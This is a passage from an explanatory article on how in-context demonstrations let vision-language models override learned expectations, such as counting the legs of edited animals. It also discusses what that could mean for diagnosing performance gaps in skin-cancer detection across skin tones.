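Shuffling the labels in the demonstrations showed which models were using the demonstrations. On simple drawings, 32 demonstrations with shuffled labels lowered the 235-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 81.1% to 57.5%, while the 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy hardly changed (63.7% to 63.4%). A model that ignores wrong labels probably also learns little from correct ones. Rostami likewise found that some models withstand added demonstrations but rely on what they learned in training.

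### What changes inside the model

Wang and colleagues also examined which parts of an image the models used. Qwen3-VL divides each image into 256 tokens. The researchers used two methods to translate a model's internal representation of a token into approximate words. They classed a token as supporting the usual answer if it translated to "peacock" and the correct answer if it translated to "leg".

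They then measured attention, the weight the model gives to each token when it produces its answer. If the attention on the image were spread evenly, each image token would get about 0.0039. In Qwen3-VL 32B, 16 demonstrations reduced the average weight of a "peacock" token by 0.0029 and raised that of a "leg" token by 0.0012. The changes went in the same direction in a smaller Qwen model and two Gemma models.

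Attention alone doesn't show what causes an error, so the researchers also let the model process the whole image but blocked it from attending to the "peacock" tokens while answering. As a control, they blocked the same number of unrelated tokens. The first three columns of figures are for prompts without demonstrations.

| Model and task | Nothing blocked | Unrelated tokens blocked | Identity tokens blocked | 16 demonstrations, nothing blocked |
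|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B, legs | 32.1% | 28.2% | 46.3% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B, colour | 80.3% | 83.8% | 95.3% | 92.2% |
| Gemma-4 31B, legs | 40.9% | 36.5% | 58.8% | 73.9% |
| Gemma-4 31B, colour | 82.5% | 82.5% | 91.7% | 92.8% |

Blocking the tokens that identify the animal improved accuracy without any demonstrations. This is strong evidence that the models could already extract the right answer from many of these images, and that identifying the animal caused them to answer wrongly. The gains were smaller on the other three tasks, but blocking identity tokens beat both comparisons on all of them.

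The evidence that demonstrations work in the same way is less direct. With 16 demonstrations, blocking the "leg" tokens lowered counting accuracy from 54.4% to 24.3%, so the model relied on those tokens. But hiding the legs should hurt any model that counts legs, and the researchers do not report the same test without demonstrations.

### Suppressed and missing abilities

Demonstrations helped much less when errors came from the model's visual perception. Among the edited animals, the gains were smaller for those with four or five legs, which are harder to count than one or two. Wang and colleagues then tested counting on 450 drawings of 8 to 16 simple shapes, where the model had no misleading expectation about the number. The results suggest that demonstrations did not teach the model to count, because their effect varied from one number to the next, and for some numbers, such as 10 and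 15, accuracy fell below the zero-shot score.

The researchers conclude that demonstrations can select an ability the model already has but that is suppressed, but do not reliably supply a missing one. With 50 drawings for each number, the variation in results is partly noise, but a large and general improvement should still have been visible. The test used only 16 demonstrations, so it does not show whether several hundred could improve counting.

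"Missing" here has to mean that the model can't perceive something, not that it doesn't know a rule. Kossen and colleagues asked language models to tell which of two people had written a private message. The models could not have seen these messages in training, but they learned from demonstrations to do better than chance. They already recognised features of writing style and only had to learn which features belonged to whom. Demonstrations can therefore teach a new link between a label and a feature the model can already perceive. They could probably teach a dermatology model what an unfamiliar diagnosis looks like if it can already make out the relevant colours and borders.

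### What this could mean for gaps between groups

Nobody appears to have tested this distinction on patient groups, so applying it to them is an inference. A performance gap between groups may come from a stereotyped expectation, as when a model associates melanoma with older white men, or from a shifted threshold, where the model requires stronger evidence to predict cancer in one group. Demonstrations could plausibly correct both. If the model instead detects lesions poorly on dark skin, demonstrations should do little, even if they are carefully balanced.

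The two situations can lead the model to miss the same share of malignant lesions, which is the figure that matters most to patients. Suppose that on light skin, the model's suspicion scores are normally distributed in each class, and malignant lesions score 1.5 standard deviations higher than benign ones on average. On dark skin, the model either separates the two classes equally well but sets its threshold one standard deviation too high, or uses the same threshold but separates them by only 0.5 standard deviations. The AUC measures how well the model ranks malignant lesions above benign ones.

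| Group | Cancers caught | False alarms | AUC | False alarms if the model caught 77% of cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light skin | 77% | 23% | 0.86 | 23% |
| Dark skin, threshold too high | 40% | 4% | 0.86 | 23% |
| Dark skin, lesions hard to see | 40% | 23% | 0.64 | 60% |

In both cases, the model misses 60% of the cancers on dark skin. If the threshold is the problem, demonstrations that lower it could close the gap completely. If perception is the problem, lowering the threshold would catch more cancers only by falsely flagging most of the healthy patients. A hospital that knew only that demonstrations raised the share of cancers caught could not tell which had happened.

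Comparing AUC between groups, using the model's probabilities or a suspicion score it states, is the simplest way to distinguish a shifted decision threshold from a missing perceptual ability. Equal AUCs would suggest a shifted threshold, while a lower AUC for one group would suggest a perceptual problem, provided that both groups have similar types of cancer. In BiasICL, GPT-4o increasingly answered "malignant" for dark skin, whichever skin tone the demonstrations showed, which looks more like a shifted threshold. The older classifiers that Daneshjou and colleagues tested ranked lesions on dark skin at or near chance, which looks more like a missing ability.

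The comparison needs many patients. With 13 cancers and 39 benign lesions in each group, as in the BiasICL skin test, the difference between AUCs of 0.86 and 0.64 would have a standard error of about 0.12, so even a gap that large could be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues' methods can be adapted for further checks. One is to shuffle the labels within each group's demonstrations, which keeps the base rates but breaks the link between image and diagnosis. If the gap between groups shrinks as much with shuffled labels as with correct ones, the demonstrations have probably only moved the threshold. Another is to ask the model only about visible features, such as whether a lesion has an irregular border. A model that describes lesions equally well in both groups but diagnoses them less accurately in one probably has a suppressed ability.

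With an open model, researchers could also block the tokens that reveal a patient's group, although this would be hard with skin photographs. They could instead train a simple classifier on the model's internal representations of the images. If the classifier separates malignant from benign lesions on dark skin much better than the model's own answers do, the representations contain information that the model isn't using.

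The account also suggests choosing demonstrations that contradict the associations the model learned in training. To counter the association between melanoma and older white men, a set would need harmless moles in such patients and melanomas in younger people and in Black patients. Including equal numbers of patients from each group would not be enough if the cases all fit the learned association.

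However, correcting an expectation can also make a model less accurate. Some expectations about age and disease are accurate, and a model that can't read an image well may make fewer errors overall by relying on them, as it apparently did with normal animals' legs. A test would therefore have to include both typical and atypical patients in every group.

Wang and colleagues note that a model that relies on expectations instead of the image may rely on stereotypes, and they consider it important for fairness to tell the two kinds of failure apart. But they tested models on animals, traffic signs and everyday objects, and did not measure differences between groups of people. Their results are a good reason to run the experiment on patients, but they are not evidence of how it would turn out.
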